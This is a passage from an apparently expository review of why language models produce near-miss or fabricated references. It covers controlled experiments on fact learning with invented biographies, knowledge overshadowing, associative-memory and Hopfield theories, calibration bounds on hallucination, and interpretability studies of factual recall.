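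The parts of a reference also appear in one of a few fixed orders, and the page range nearly always follows the volume number. A model could therefore memorize a reference word for word and still depend on the volume to produce the pages. If it got the year and volume wrong, it would lose its cue for the pages.

A fixed order can even make a model link unrelated attributes. In another version of the biographies, the university always came before the field of study, although Allen-Zhu and Li had chosen the two independently. The probes became much better at predicting the field of study once the model had read the university. The employer's city, which does depend on another attribute, was the hardest to recall, apparently because the model had linked it to the employer instead of the person. A journal's volume number similarly depends on the journal and year.

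A model can recall a fact it has read in only one version if it has read similar facts in several. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five reworded and shuffled biographies each. They then trained the model on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the model had still read only one biography of each. When another language model wrote the biographies in more natural prose, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The model presumably learned to link attributes to names from the celebrities, then did so for everyone else. Adding general text instead of the celebrity biographies didn't help. A model might similarly learn from famous papers how to store obscure ones, but perhaps only in fields that people write about in varied ways.

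### Learning facts and questions together

Mixing questions about half of the people into the training from the start also helps. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person.

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) looked into why in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*. They further trained three open, already trained models, with 2.8 to 4 billion weights, on biographies of 10,000 invented people. In two-stage training, a model read all the biographies first and then practised on questions about half of the people. In mixed training, it read the same biographies and questions shuffled together. On questions about the other half, models given mixed training scored over 38 percentage points higher. Models trained either way had learned the biographies and the practice questions,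 so the difference was in recall.

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues then compared a model's hidden states when it was about to produce the same attribute in a biography and in an answer. Recall usually succeeded when the two states were similar enough. For one attribute they examined closely, the states were similar enough in 76% of cases after mixed training but only 20% after two-stage training. After mixed training, the model drew mainly on the person's name and the kind of attribute, both of which a question also contains. After two-stage training, it relied on all the preceding text in the biography.

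Here the model has clearly learned a value but can't recall it from the question asked. It is less clear how often this happens in commercial models. Their training text contains questions and answers on a huge range of subjects, which makes it more like mixed training. But very few people ask for a paper's page numbers, so a model may have seen them almost only in the reference itself.

### How facts emerge during training

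Allen-Zhu and Li tested their models at the end of training, while Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked a model as it learned in *How do language models learn facts?*. Their model had 44 million weights and usually trained on 64,000 invented people, with a new biography each time a person appeared. Each person's six attributes were independent of one another, and every sentence contained the full name. To measure knowledge without asking questions, they checked how well the model completed sentences about a person that it had never seen.

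The model learned in three phases. It very quickly learned which values exist and how common they are. Then its performance stopped improving for a long time. Finally, it began to learn facts about individuals.

During the plateau, the model did as well as an ideal guesser who knows how common each university is overall but nothing about any particular person. The model would complete a sentence about someone's education with a real university, but it would be the right one only by chance.

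The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Zucchet and colleagues found that during the plateau, the model learned to attend more to the person's name when it was about to write an attribute. To test whether this learning caused the plateau, they trained a new model from scratch but replaced its attention patterns with those of an already trained model. When the patterns came from after the trained model's plateau, the new model had no plateau.

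They also varied how often each person appeared, with the *i*-th most frequent person appearing in proportion to 1/*i*^α. When α is 0, everyone appears equally often, and when α is 1, the most frequent person appears a thousand times as often as the thousandth. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, since the model could learn where to look from the people who appeared often. But it then took longer to learn the facts about people who appeared rarely. An uneven distribution was therefore better when there were many people or little time to train, and a more even one was better otherwise.

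Training on a small group first and then adding everyone else worked even better. With 128,000 people, the model trained this way got 94.9% of attributes right. A model trained on only 83,000 of them would have got about 63% right across all 128,000, even though it recalled the attributes of its own group almost perfectly.

In these experiments, a fact's frequency in the training data often affects how quickly a model learns it more than whether the model learns it at all. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) also trained models on biographies, some of which appeared more often than others. The models learned the frequent biographies faster, but after 100 passes through the data they answered about 80% of questions correctly in every frequency group.

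Real training usually doesn't give a rare fact that many chances, because the model also has to read everything else. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) mixed biographies with other text. When the biographies made up a small share *r* of the mixture, the training needed to reach a given accuracy grew exponentially with 1/*r*, or faster. Halving a small share could require far more than twice the training. Forgetting may be part of the reason. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added fictional facts to a model's training. Each time the model read a fact, it assigned that fact a slightly higher probability, but the gain faded unless the model read the fact again.

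Zucchet and colleagues tested their model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. Shortly after the model began to learn facts about individuals, it started to give confident wrong answers about these unfamiliar people, and its predictions about them became worse than the ideal guesser's. On average, it was still less confident about them than about people in its training data. Training that teaches a model one paper's co-authors may therefore also lead it to name particular co-authors for a paper it has never learned.

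### Whether a person's attributes come together

Zucchet and colleagues averaged their results over all six attributes, so the results don't show whether the model learns a person's attributes together. In one run, 8,000 of the 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the rest, and accuracy on the rest was about 50%. The model could have recalled all six attributes for half of these less frequent people and none for the other half, or three attributes for each person. If it had recalled each attribute independently with a 50% chance, it would have recalled all six for fewer than 2% of them. Counting the people for whom it recalled all six in that run would show whether it learned the attributes together.

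Allen-Zhu and Li's probes give a partial answer. In the version with five differently worded biographies in a fixed order, they tested what the probes could predict when the name was the only personal information the model had read. The table gives the probes' accuracy on the first token of four attributes, in the order they appear in the biography.

| Attribute | Probe accuracy (%) | Accuracy of the most common guess (%) |
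|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 100 | 8.3 |
| Birth city | 44.6 | 2.5 |
| Field of study | 42.0 | 4.0 |
| Employer | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The model had read all four attributes equally often, yet it had linked some to the person much more strongly than others. Position in the text alone can produce a ranking similar to the one Niimi explains by frequency, in which models learn the most common fields of a reference first. Position could also affect how well models learn page ranges, which come near the end of a reference.

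*ContinuousBench* (2026) studied the order of learning more directly, using invented creatures modelled on Pokémon, each with attributes such as a type, weight, height and signature move. Models learned gradually across all the creatures and attributes, rather than one creature or one attribute at a time, so at any point before the end they knew some attributes of a creature and not others. This partial knowledge is enough to produce near misses, even without any confusion between records. The gaps had mostly closed after the models trained on a collection in which each fact appeared about 200 times. Those with 1 billion weights then answered 85 to 88% of questions exactly, and those with 4 billion answered over 96%.

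### When a common fact replaces a rare one

The biography experiments mostly study facts that a model has not learned or can't retrieve. Researchers designed the experiments on knowledge overshadowing to produce displacement instead.

The training text contains two sets of true statements that share some of their words, *X*. The statements in the common set add the words *a* and lead to one answer, and those in the rare set add the words *b* and lead to another:

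*X* + *a* → *Y*ₐ (*m* statements)

*X* + *b* → *Y*ᵦ (*n* statements, with *n* smaller than *m*)

Overshadowing occurs when the model reads *X* + *b* and answers *Y*ₐ. In effect, it has ignored *b*. The relative error rate compares how often this happens with how often the model gives the same answer when it should:

*R* = P(*Y*ₐ given *X* + *b*) / P(*Y*ₐ given *X* + *a*)

In one example from *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, each question is about the location of a made-up event. Five training items have the answer "Dubai", including one about Leonardo Balada accepting a job and moving to Paris. A sixth, about the company Majorette moving its headquarters from Paris to London, has the answer "Istanbul". The shared words are the question, and the distinctive words are the description of the event. Suppose the model answers "Dubai" 90% of the time when that is the right answer and 45% of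 the time when asked about Majorette. Then *R* is 0.45/0.90, or 0.5.

Two ratios describe the imbalance. The relative frequency *P* is *m*/*n*, which is 5 here. The relative length *L* is the number of tokens in *X* and *b* together divided by the number in *b*. In the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" is distinctive, so *L* is 7. A model completed this prompt with "Kim Jong Un".

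*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* trained models from scratch on sentences made of random tokens, with *P* between 2 and 100 and *L* between 1 and 100. The error rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each ratio:

*R* = α log(*P*/*P*₀) and *R* = β log(*L*/*L*₀)

Here α, β, *P*₀ and *L*₀ are constants fitted to the results, and this α is unrelated to the one in the biography experiments. According to this law, going from 5 to 10 common statements per rare one adds as much error as going from 50 to 100. The fitted lines also predicted the error rates of other models that the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. The average prediction error was 8.0% of the actual rate, so if the actual rate were 50%, the prediction would typically be off by four points.

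The earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in the 2024 paper that introduced overshadowing, show how well a logarithmic rule fits individual models. These are some of their relative error rates, as percentages:

| Model and task | *P* = 10 | *P* = 25 | *P* = 50 | *P* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, locations of events | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| Pythia-410M, locations of events | 30.4 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 60.0 |
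| Pythia-1B, random tokens | 38.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 |

For Llama-2-7B, a logarithmic line through the first and last values predicts 60.4 and 67.4 for the two in between, very close to the actual values. For Pythia-410M, the same method predicts 42.2 at *P* = 25, well above the actual 33.6. The error rate of Pythia-1B rises steeply and then levels off because it is already near its maximum. The law therefore summarizes the general trend well, but I would not use it to predict a particular model's errors.

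The evidence that larger models make more of these errors is weaker. Averaged over the four values of *P* in the test with random tokens, the rate was 77.3% for the smallest Pythia model, with 160 million weights, and 82.1% for the largest, with 2.8 billion. The three in between were all at about 78%. Rates of nearly 90% or more came from other families of models, which differ in more than size. Larger deployed models recall more rare facts than smaller ones, so their better learning must usually outweigh any such effect.

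A wrong answer alone doesn't show that the model had stored the right one, so *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* also tested a method meant to recover the rare answer. The method hides the distinctive words, checks which answers the model favors without them, and lowers the scores of those answers. In the test with random tokens, this raised accuracy from 20.8% to 46.8% for Llama-2-7B and from 21.6% to 49.5% for Mistral-7B. The method adds no information about the right answer, and random tokens are nearly impossible to guess, so the models must have stored many of the rare answers they had failed to give.

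In one example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures: How does Inductive Bias Influence Scaling", a paper by Yi Tay and others, and it answered "Kaplan". Jared Kaplan is the first author of a much better-known paper on scaling laws. This is the error overshadowing would produce, with "scaling laws" as the words the two titles share and the rest of the title as the distinctive ones. But it is a single case, and nobody outside DeepSeek can check how often each paper appears in the training text.

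Similar names can also cause interference when a model learns something new. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a model further on a mixture of facts it knew and facts it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak. They then taught it invented facts with two kinds of names. After learning that a city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new places had codes such as "Loc_fcfb42" instead, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. If the weights had just run out of space, the model would have forgotten facts in both cases. Paper titles within a field are much more like Bergadena than like random codes, so they should be prone to the same interference.

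### From invented people to real references

The fields of a real reference are correlated, because researchers often write with the same co-authors and a journal publishes on certain subjects. A model can therefore use the fields it has learned to predict the others, whereas it can do little better than guess a person's university when the attributes are independent. Many of its predictions for a reference will be right, which makes the model seem to have memorized more than it has, and the wrong ones will look plausible.

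Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, added such correlations to invented biographies. They gave each surname a preferred value for an attribute. Each person had their surname's preferred value with probability ρ and otherwise got a random one. As ρ rose, models with 100 million to 1 billion weights became worse at recalling facts about people in their training data and declined fewer questions about people who weren't in it.

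The loss of recall is surprising, because with a high ρ a model could answer many of the questions from the surname alone. Wang and colleagues had trained these models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, so some of the lost answers may have been refusals. Still, the result suggests that experiments with independent attributes may underestimate how often a model gives a typical value in place of the true one. Questions about papers that a researcher wrote with someone other than their usual co-author would be an obvious place to look for such errors.

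We also can't learn much about fabricated fields from biographies. Apart from the dates, their attributes come from short lists, so a wrong university is nearly always one that other people in the data attended. Page ranges and DOIs don't come from a short list, and a model can easily make up one that belongs to no paper.

A model with 44 or 124 million weights that reads only biographies is also very different from a commercial model, which is much larger and learns references as a tiny part of its training. The basic contrast between memorizing a fact and being able to recall it holds in models with up to 4 billion weights. But Allen-Zhu and Li, and Zucchet and colleagues, always used biographies that include all six attributes. They varied how often a person appears, but not how often that person's biographies mention the employer. Leaving the employer out of nine biographies in ten would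 much more closely imitate a famous paper whose page range is rarely printed.

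## Theories of why stored facts mix

The overshadowing experiments show that a common fact can replace a rare one the model has also stored, but they don't show what happens in the weights to cause this. Researchers have studied the cause in networks simple enough to analyze mathematically. In some of these networks, stored facts interfere with one another, which would produce substituted fields. Other theories cover facts the model never stored properly, so that it has to guess and may produce fabricated fields.

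### Facts stored as a sum

A linear associative memory stores all its facts in one grid of numbers, called a matrix. Each fact has a key, a vector that stands for the question (such as "co-author of paper A"), and a value, a vector that stands for the answer (a name). Multiplying every number in the value by every number in the key gives a matrix for that fact, and the memory is a weighted sum of these matrices:

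*W* = Σ αᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of fact *i*, and αᵢ is its strength. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) shows that gradient descent, the usual training method, produces weight matrices of a similar form.

To recall a fact, the network multiplies the matrix by the question's key, *q*, compares the result with every possible answer, and picks the answer with the highest score. If the answers' vectors don't overlap, each stored fact adds αᵢ × (kᵢ · *q*) to the score of its own answer. The term kᵢ · *q* measures how much the fact's key overlaps with the question's, from 1 if they are identical to 0 if they are unrelated.

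The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has read the name of paper A's first author 40 times but its co-author's name only 8 times. It has read the name of each author of a similar paper B 50 times. Each fact's strength equals the number of times the model has read it, and the two papers' keys for the same field overlap by 0.3. Someone then asks who wrote paper A.

| Field of paper A | Score of A's author | Score of B's author | Model's answer |
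|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 40 × 1 = 40 | 50 × 0.3 = 15 | A's first author |
| Co-author | 8 × 1 = 8 | 50 × 0.3 = 15 | B's co-author |

The result is a near miss with one substituted field, and the same mechanism produces both the right name and the wrong one. B's author outscores one of A's authors whenever the overlap is greater than the ratio of the two counts, which is 8/50 (0.16) for A's co-author and 40/50 (0.8) for A's first author. Any overlap between those values would give the same near miss. The reverse error is unlikely, since A's co-author would score only 2.4 against 50 in a question about paper B.

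In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe the competition between two answers with a similar formula. The odds of the right answer are the ratio of how common the two associations were in training, multiplied by the ratio of how closely they fit the question. With the numbers above, the odds of A's co-author would be (8/50) × (1/0.3), or 8 to 15.

To test the effect of frequency, Tong and colleagues further trained three models on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people, varying how often certain facts appeared. The models' preferences shifted toward the more frequent associations. In Ministral-3, the shift grew from 0.013 with no imbalance to 0.564 with the largest imbalance on the researchers' scale, but in Llama-3.2 it grew only from 0.002 to 0.064. In a separate test with real scientists, strong associations between a keyword and one of two candidates were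 about as common in right answers as in wrong ones. A strong rival association therefore doesn't cause an error unless it outweighs the evidence for the right answer.

The memory in the worked example only adds facts, whereas training a language model also lowers the scores of wrong answers. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, note that the plain sum corresponds to a single step of gradient descent on a simple objective. With only papers A and B to store, more training could remove the error, because some matrix gives the right answer for both. The error would last only if the rare fact appeared too few times in training for the model to correct it, or if the memory had to hold too many other facts.

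### How many facts fit

If no two keys overlapped, a matrix with *d* rows and *d* columns could store only *d* facts. Nichani and colleagues prove that with random keys, which overlap slightly, it can store nearly *d*² facts. Storing many facts in few weights therefore involves some interference. They also prove that a one-layer transformer can store a number of facts roughly proportional to its number of weights, and they confirm this by training small models.

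Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for large memories with random keys and values. A linear memory can recall all *n* facts correctly only if

*d*² > 2*n* ln *n*

The right answer to a question scores about 1, while interference gives each wrong answer a random score with a typical size of √*n*/*d*. The largest of *n* such scores is about √(2*n* ln *n*)/*d*, and once that reaches 1, the right answer no longer has the highest score. By this rough calculation, a million facts need about 28 million weights, or 28 per fact.

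Beyond the limit, the right answer can still rank near the top. This might help explain why GPT-4o could usually pick a little-cited paper's author list from four options but could hardly ever write it. If the right answer outranks 95% of the wrong ones, it has an 86% chance (0.95³) of outranking three random wrong answers, but among 100,000 wrong answers, about 5,000 would still rank above it.

However, these results assume that no two papers are especially similar. When such a memory fails, the wrong answer could come from any record, so the model might name a dentist as the author of a computing paper. The theory can explain confusion between related papers only if it also assumes that those papers have similar keys, as in the worked example.

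Limited storage also favors common facts. If a model has *B* bits for its facts and each answer could be any of *M* values, Nichani and colleagues show that its average loss, a measure of prediction error, is at least

log *M* × (share of questions about facts outside the *B*/log *M* most common)

If there are 1,000 possible names, each fact takes about 10 bits to store, so a million bits would hold about 100,000 facts. The model does best by storing the most common ones, which fits the evidence on citation counts.

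A model can also give another record's value without any interference. Nichani and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer goes through a training stage in which it ignores the subject of a question and uses only the question's type. Asked for the capital of France, it would name a random country's capital. This stage resembles the plateau that Zucchet and colleagues observed with invented biographies. So when a model gives another record's value, that doesn't prove its weights ever stored the right one.

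### Hopfield networks and false memories

A Hopfield network is an associative memory that completes a pattern from a damaged or partial copy. In the classical version, published in 1982, each of its *N* units is either +1 or −1, and a formula assigns an energy to every possible state of the network. The energy is lower when the state closely matches a stored pattern:

energy = −½ Σ (overlap with each stored pattern)²

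The network changes one unit at a time to lower the energy until no single change lowers it further. It has then reached a minimum, which should be one of the stored patterns.

Storing patterns also creates spurious minima, which match none of the stored patterns. Gayrard (2025) proves in *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* that many blends of random patterns are minima. The simplest blend sets each unit to the majority value among three patterns, so it matches each pattern at about three quarters of the units. Two random patterns can't form such a blend because there is no majority at the units where they differ.

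The number of three-way blends grows with the cube of the number of patterns. They exist even when the network holds far fewer patterns than its capacity of about 0.138*N*. A three-way blend has an energy of −0.375, compared with −0.5 for a stored pattern, so its minimum is shallower.

Interference can also distort a memory without blending it with others. *Uninformative memories will prevail* (2007) describes how the minima move slightly away from the patterns as a network stores more of them, and later disappear. A network that settles in one of these shifted minima recalls most of a pattern but gets a few elements wrong, similar to a reference that is correct except for a few details.

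Modern Hopfield networks use an exponential function in place of the square, which greatly increases their capacity. One version settles in a state *x* that satisfies

*x* = Σ softmax(β *x* · ξᵢ) ξᵢ

where the ξᵢ are the stored patterns. The softmax function turns similarity scores into weights that add up to 1, and β controls how strongly the most similar pattern dominates. Attention in a transformer uses the same kind of weighted average.

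*Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (Hoover, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that in this version, blends form only when the minima of several patterns merge, and the network can then no longer recall those patterns separately. In a common form of the energy, two equally weighted patterns merge when they are less than 2/√β apart. Hoover and colleagues also designed another version that keeps every original pattern while adding new minima, and in the version Gayrard studied, blends can exist alongside the originals.

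### Two merged papers on image generation

Niimi uses Hopfield networks to interpret one of GPT-4.1's near misses. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, in the 2014 conference paper "Generative adversarial nets". In 2020, they published the article "Generative adversarial networks" in *Communications of the ACM*. The table compares GPT-4.1's entry with the 2020 article.

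| Field | GPT-4.1's entry | 2020 article |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives | Generative adversarial networks |
| Year | 2023 | 2020 |
| Venue | Communications of the ACM | the same |
| Volume and issue | 66(2) | 63(11) |
| Pages | 84–96 | 139–144 |

The title begins like that of the 2014 paper, and the venue is from the 2020 article. Niimi suggests that the two records, and perhaps surveys with similar titles, are so close together that their minima merged, but calls this "a conceptual analogy rather than a direct mechanistic proof."

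Most of the entry has simpler explanations. The year matches the example in Niimi's prompt, and the volume follows from the year. The subtitle is the same as in "Representation Learning: A Review and New Perspectives", a well-known 2013 survey whose first author, Yoshua Bengio, also worked on both Goodfellow papers. After writing a topic and a colon, the model could have continued with a familiar subtitle even if no memories had merged.

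The mathematical match between attention and Hopfield networks doesn't show that a language model stores each paper as an energy minimum. When the model answers a question, attention compares hidden states of the text in its context, not papers it read in training.

If the minima had merged as in the version of the Hopfield network closest to attention, GPT-4.1 should be unable to recall either original paper correctly, whatever the prompt. This would be easy to test, since a correct reference to the 2014 paper would count against that explanation, though not against every explanation based on Hopfield networks.

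### Facts that a model has read only once

Even a model with unlimited storage would have to guess about facts it had never read. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses this to show that some models must make false statements even if everything in their training text is true. The argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if statements it gives a certain probability occur about that often, on average, in real text.

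Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once. About 20% of the birthdays in further text of the same kind would then be new, according to a statistical rule called the Good–Turing estimate. A calibrated model must therefore put about 20% of its probability on birthdays absent from its training text. It can't distinguish the true ones from the false, and there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

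With at least 99% probability over possible training sets, Kalai and Vempala's bound is

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible false statements) − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of training documents. They assume that each document contains at most one fact, that the documents are independent samples with no errors, and that all unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. The facts must also be arbitrary, meaning that no rule would let the model work them out.

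Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extend the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Their bound is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of examples and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, *E* is 364. If *s* is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, the minimum error rate is 18.9% with a billion examples but only 7.7% with a million. The argument is therefore most informative for very large training sets.

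*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the idea in controlled experiments. Concentrating a model's probability on facts it had learned well made it less calibrated but reduced its false statements. A calibrated model has to make these errors only because it gives some probability to statements it did not see in training.

The argument doesn't directly explain false references. Kalai and Vempala expect most publications to appear several times in the training text, and they see no statistical reason for models to make errors about those. They suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause, while Kalai and colleagues point to models that represent the facts poorly. But both papers treat the reference as a single fact. A paper's title might appear hundreds of times and its page range only once. The argument would then apply to the page range.

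Fields also differ in how easy they are to guess. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) drops the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If the plausible ones have a 50% chance of being true, a model that states them will make one correct new statement for every false one. The paper is about scientific discovery, but the same reasoning would apply to references. A model might correctly guess the venue from a paper's subject half the time but almost never guess the page numbers, and so produce a partly correct reference without having stored either field.

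### Errors from limited memory

Guo and Li (2026) show in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* how errors can arise even if a model has read every fact. They consider a memory that classifies statements as true or false. When true statements are rare among plausible ones and follow no pattern, the best use of limited space is to accept all the true statements and a fraction ε of the false ones, with equal confidence. This requires about log₂(1/ε) bits per fact, so halving the number of false statements accepted takes one more bit per fact.

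With 10 bits per fact, the memory would accept about one false statement in 1,000. If a paper had 10,000 plausible page ranges, the memory would accept the right one and about ten wrong ones, with nothing to distinguish them. Guo and Li treat all false statements alike, so the wrong ranges would usually not come from a similar paper. Their theory covers judging statements rather than writing them, but it suggests why a model might assign high confidence to an invented value.

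### Why models guess instead of leaving a gap

A model that is unsure of a field could leave it blank. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Only one of the ten influential evaluations they examined gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

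One method asks a model the same question twice and declines to answer if the two answers disagree. In a test with Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%. But with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.52. Developers who choose methods by accuracy alone would reject this one even though it prevents errors.

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points, and no answer earns zero, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). With a one-point penalty, scoring each field of a reference this way would reward a model for giving a title it is sure of and leaving out page numbers it is less than 50% sure of. In *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can decline to answer. Scoring incentives could explain why a model fills in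 a field instead of leaving it blank, but not which wrong value it gives.

### Distinguishing swapped values from invented ones

The theories differ in where they expect wrong values to come from:

| Theory | Likely wrong value | Facts most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Similar keys | Value from a similar, more common record | Rare details with a common rival |
| Overloaded memory with random keys | Value from any stored record | Less common facts |
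| Merged minima | Blend of several records | Records that closely resemble one another |
| Calibration | Plausible guess, often invented | Facts read once or never |
| Limited memory | Invented value, given with confidence | Facts with no pattern, even if read often |

A swapped value is harder to tell from an invented one when a model writes the value in several tokens. If the model takes the first page from one record and the last page from another, the page range may belong to no real paper. The range would count as fabricated, although both page numbers came from stored records.

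A single reference can also combine details from real publications with invented ones. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a method of analyzing customers, the model gave one that doesn't exist. Niimi traced two of the authors' surnames, the start of the title and the journal to different real publications, but found that the rest of the title and the numerical details were made up.

Researchers could distinguish the theories more cleanly by training two copies of a model on the same invented references, but leaving paper B out of one copy's training text. Each value should be a single token, so that the model can't assemble a false one from parts. If similar keys cause the errors, the copy trained without B should name A's rare co-author correctly. If the model never learned the co-author, that copy should still get the name wrong. The overshadowing experiments came close to this, but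 they counted only errors that matched the common fact, and so didn't measure how often models invented a value.

Researchers can't easily retrain a large commercial model, but they can suppress part of the question in an open one. Tong and colleagues do this by replacing a keyword's input vectors with an average vector, then checking how the model's preference changes. DeepSeek-V3 would be a good model to test because it named Kaplan as the author of Yi Tay's paper on scaling laws and model architectures. If it names Tay with "scaling laws" suppressed, Kaplan's more famous paper probably displaced the right answer.

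## How a model finds an attribute and ties it to the right subject

A common author can displace a rare co-author in a single matrix of stored facts if similar papers have similar keys. A real language model has dozens of layers, and it processes a paper's title through many of them before it writes a venue. Interpretability researchers trace this process by reading the model's hidden states, and by changing or blocking them while the model runs. Their results suggest several points at which a model could lose one field of a reference and keep the others.

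### From subject to attribute

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the path in two older open models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and GPT-J with 6 billion. They used about 1,200 sentences for each model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model had correctly continued with "Apple". Beats Music is the subject, and "is owned by" expresses the relation, the kind of attribute the model has to supply. Recall had three steps:

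1. **Enrichment.** In the early layers, the hidden state of the subject's last token gathers many of the subject's attributes. If the relation comes later in the sentence, this token can't draw on it, so the model gathers attributes without any sign of which one it will need.
2. **Relation transfer.** Attention carries the relation to the last token of the sentence, where the model will write its answer.
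3. **Extraction.** In later layers, attention copies the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state to the last token.

To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues converted the subject's hidden state into a ranking of words and checked how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For Iron Man, the top words included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". The share of related words rose through the layers to nearly half. That share fell by about 88% when they switched off the feed-forward networks in a run of early layers, but by less than 30% when they switched off attention in the same layers. The feed-forward networks therefore seem to supply most of the attributes.

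The researchers also stopped the last token from attending to certain words across several neighboring layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35 to 45%, but in earlier layers, so the relation reaches the last token before the attribute does.

Extraction has to select the right answer from many candidates, because just before it that answer ranked only about 1,000th among the words in the subject's hidden state. For 68.2% of GPT-2's sentences, the output of attention in at least one layer then ranked the final answer first, compared with 31.3% for the feed-forward networks. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel and copy different information. In 30.2% of the cases where GPT-2 extracted the answer through attention, a head's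 weights linked the subject to the answer, so attention seems to store some facts as well as move them.

### Adding up partial answers

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that several weak contributions usually combine to produce the answer. They studied Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on 106 prompts about ten relations, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Four kinds of component add to the scores of possible answers:

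- Subject heads attend to the subject and raise its attributes, whether or not the prompt asks for them. One raised "basketball" even when the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan is from.
- Relation heads attend to the relation and raise many values of the right type, such as many countries, almost independently of the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both and make both kinds of contribution.
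- Feed-forward networks at the last token also raise many values of the right type.

Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds a point if the number is even, another adds a point if it is divisible by 3, and the answer is yes if the total is above 1.5, so neither component is enough alone. Similarly, Italy gets support both as a country and as something connected with the Colosseum.

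The sum can also give the wrong answer. Switch Transformers appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, but GPT-4.1 placed it at NeurIPS. The scores below for the paper's venue are invented.

| Component | *Journal of Machine Learning Research* | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Mixed heads | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Relation heads | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Feed-forward networks | 0.5 | 2.0 |
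| Total | 4.0 | 4.5 |

A model converts scores to probabilities by exponentiating them, so NeurIPS's lead of 0.5 gives it odds of e^0.5, or about 1.6 to 1. If these were the only two candidates, NeurIPS would have a probability of 62%. The model has stored the right venue, since the heads that attend to the title add 3.0 to the journal's score and only 1.0 to NeurIPS's. NeurIPS still scores higher overall because it is a common venue for papers in general. If those heads had added 4.0 for the journal, as they might for a fact that appeared more often in training, the journal would lead by 0.5 and have a probability of 62%.

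Subtracting the scores that don't depend on the title would recover the right venue. The overshadowing experiments used a similar method to recover rare answers.

Chughtai and colleagues did not study this failure directly. They kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's top ten, and it usually came first. The rankings do show some competition from other answers. For the university where Alan Turing was a professor, the model ranked Manchester first, Cambridge second and Edinburgh third. The relation alone can't explain which answer comes second, because a preference that didn't depend on the subject would favor the same country each time. Belgium came second for the Eiffel Tower, and Albania came second for the Colosseum. These countries must also get some support from the subject, perhaps because they are near the right one.

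If the relation alone often determined the answer, a model would give the same few answers for many subjects. ChatGPT's wrong answers about birthplaces fit this pattern, but its wrong answers about film directors don't, because it often named obscure directors.

A model's general preference for common answers is unlikely to be the main cause of near misses. A few venues and years account for a large share of papers, so a model can learn a strong preference for them, while no single co-author or page range is nearly as common. If such preferences caused most near misses, venues and years would have the most errors, but tests without search find the most errors in author lists. The preferences may even make venues more accurate, since the most common venue is often the right one.

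### What newer studies confirmed and changed

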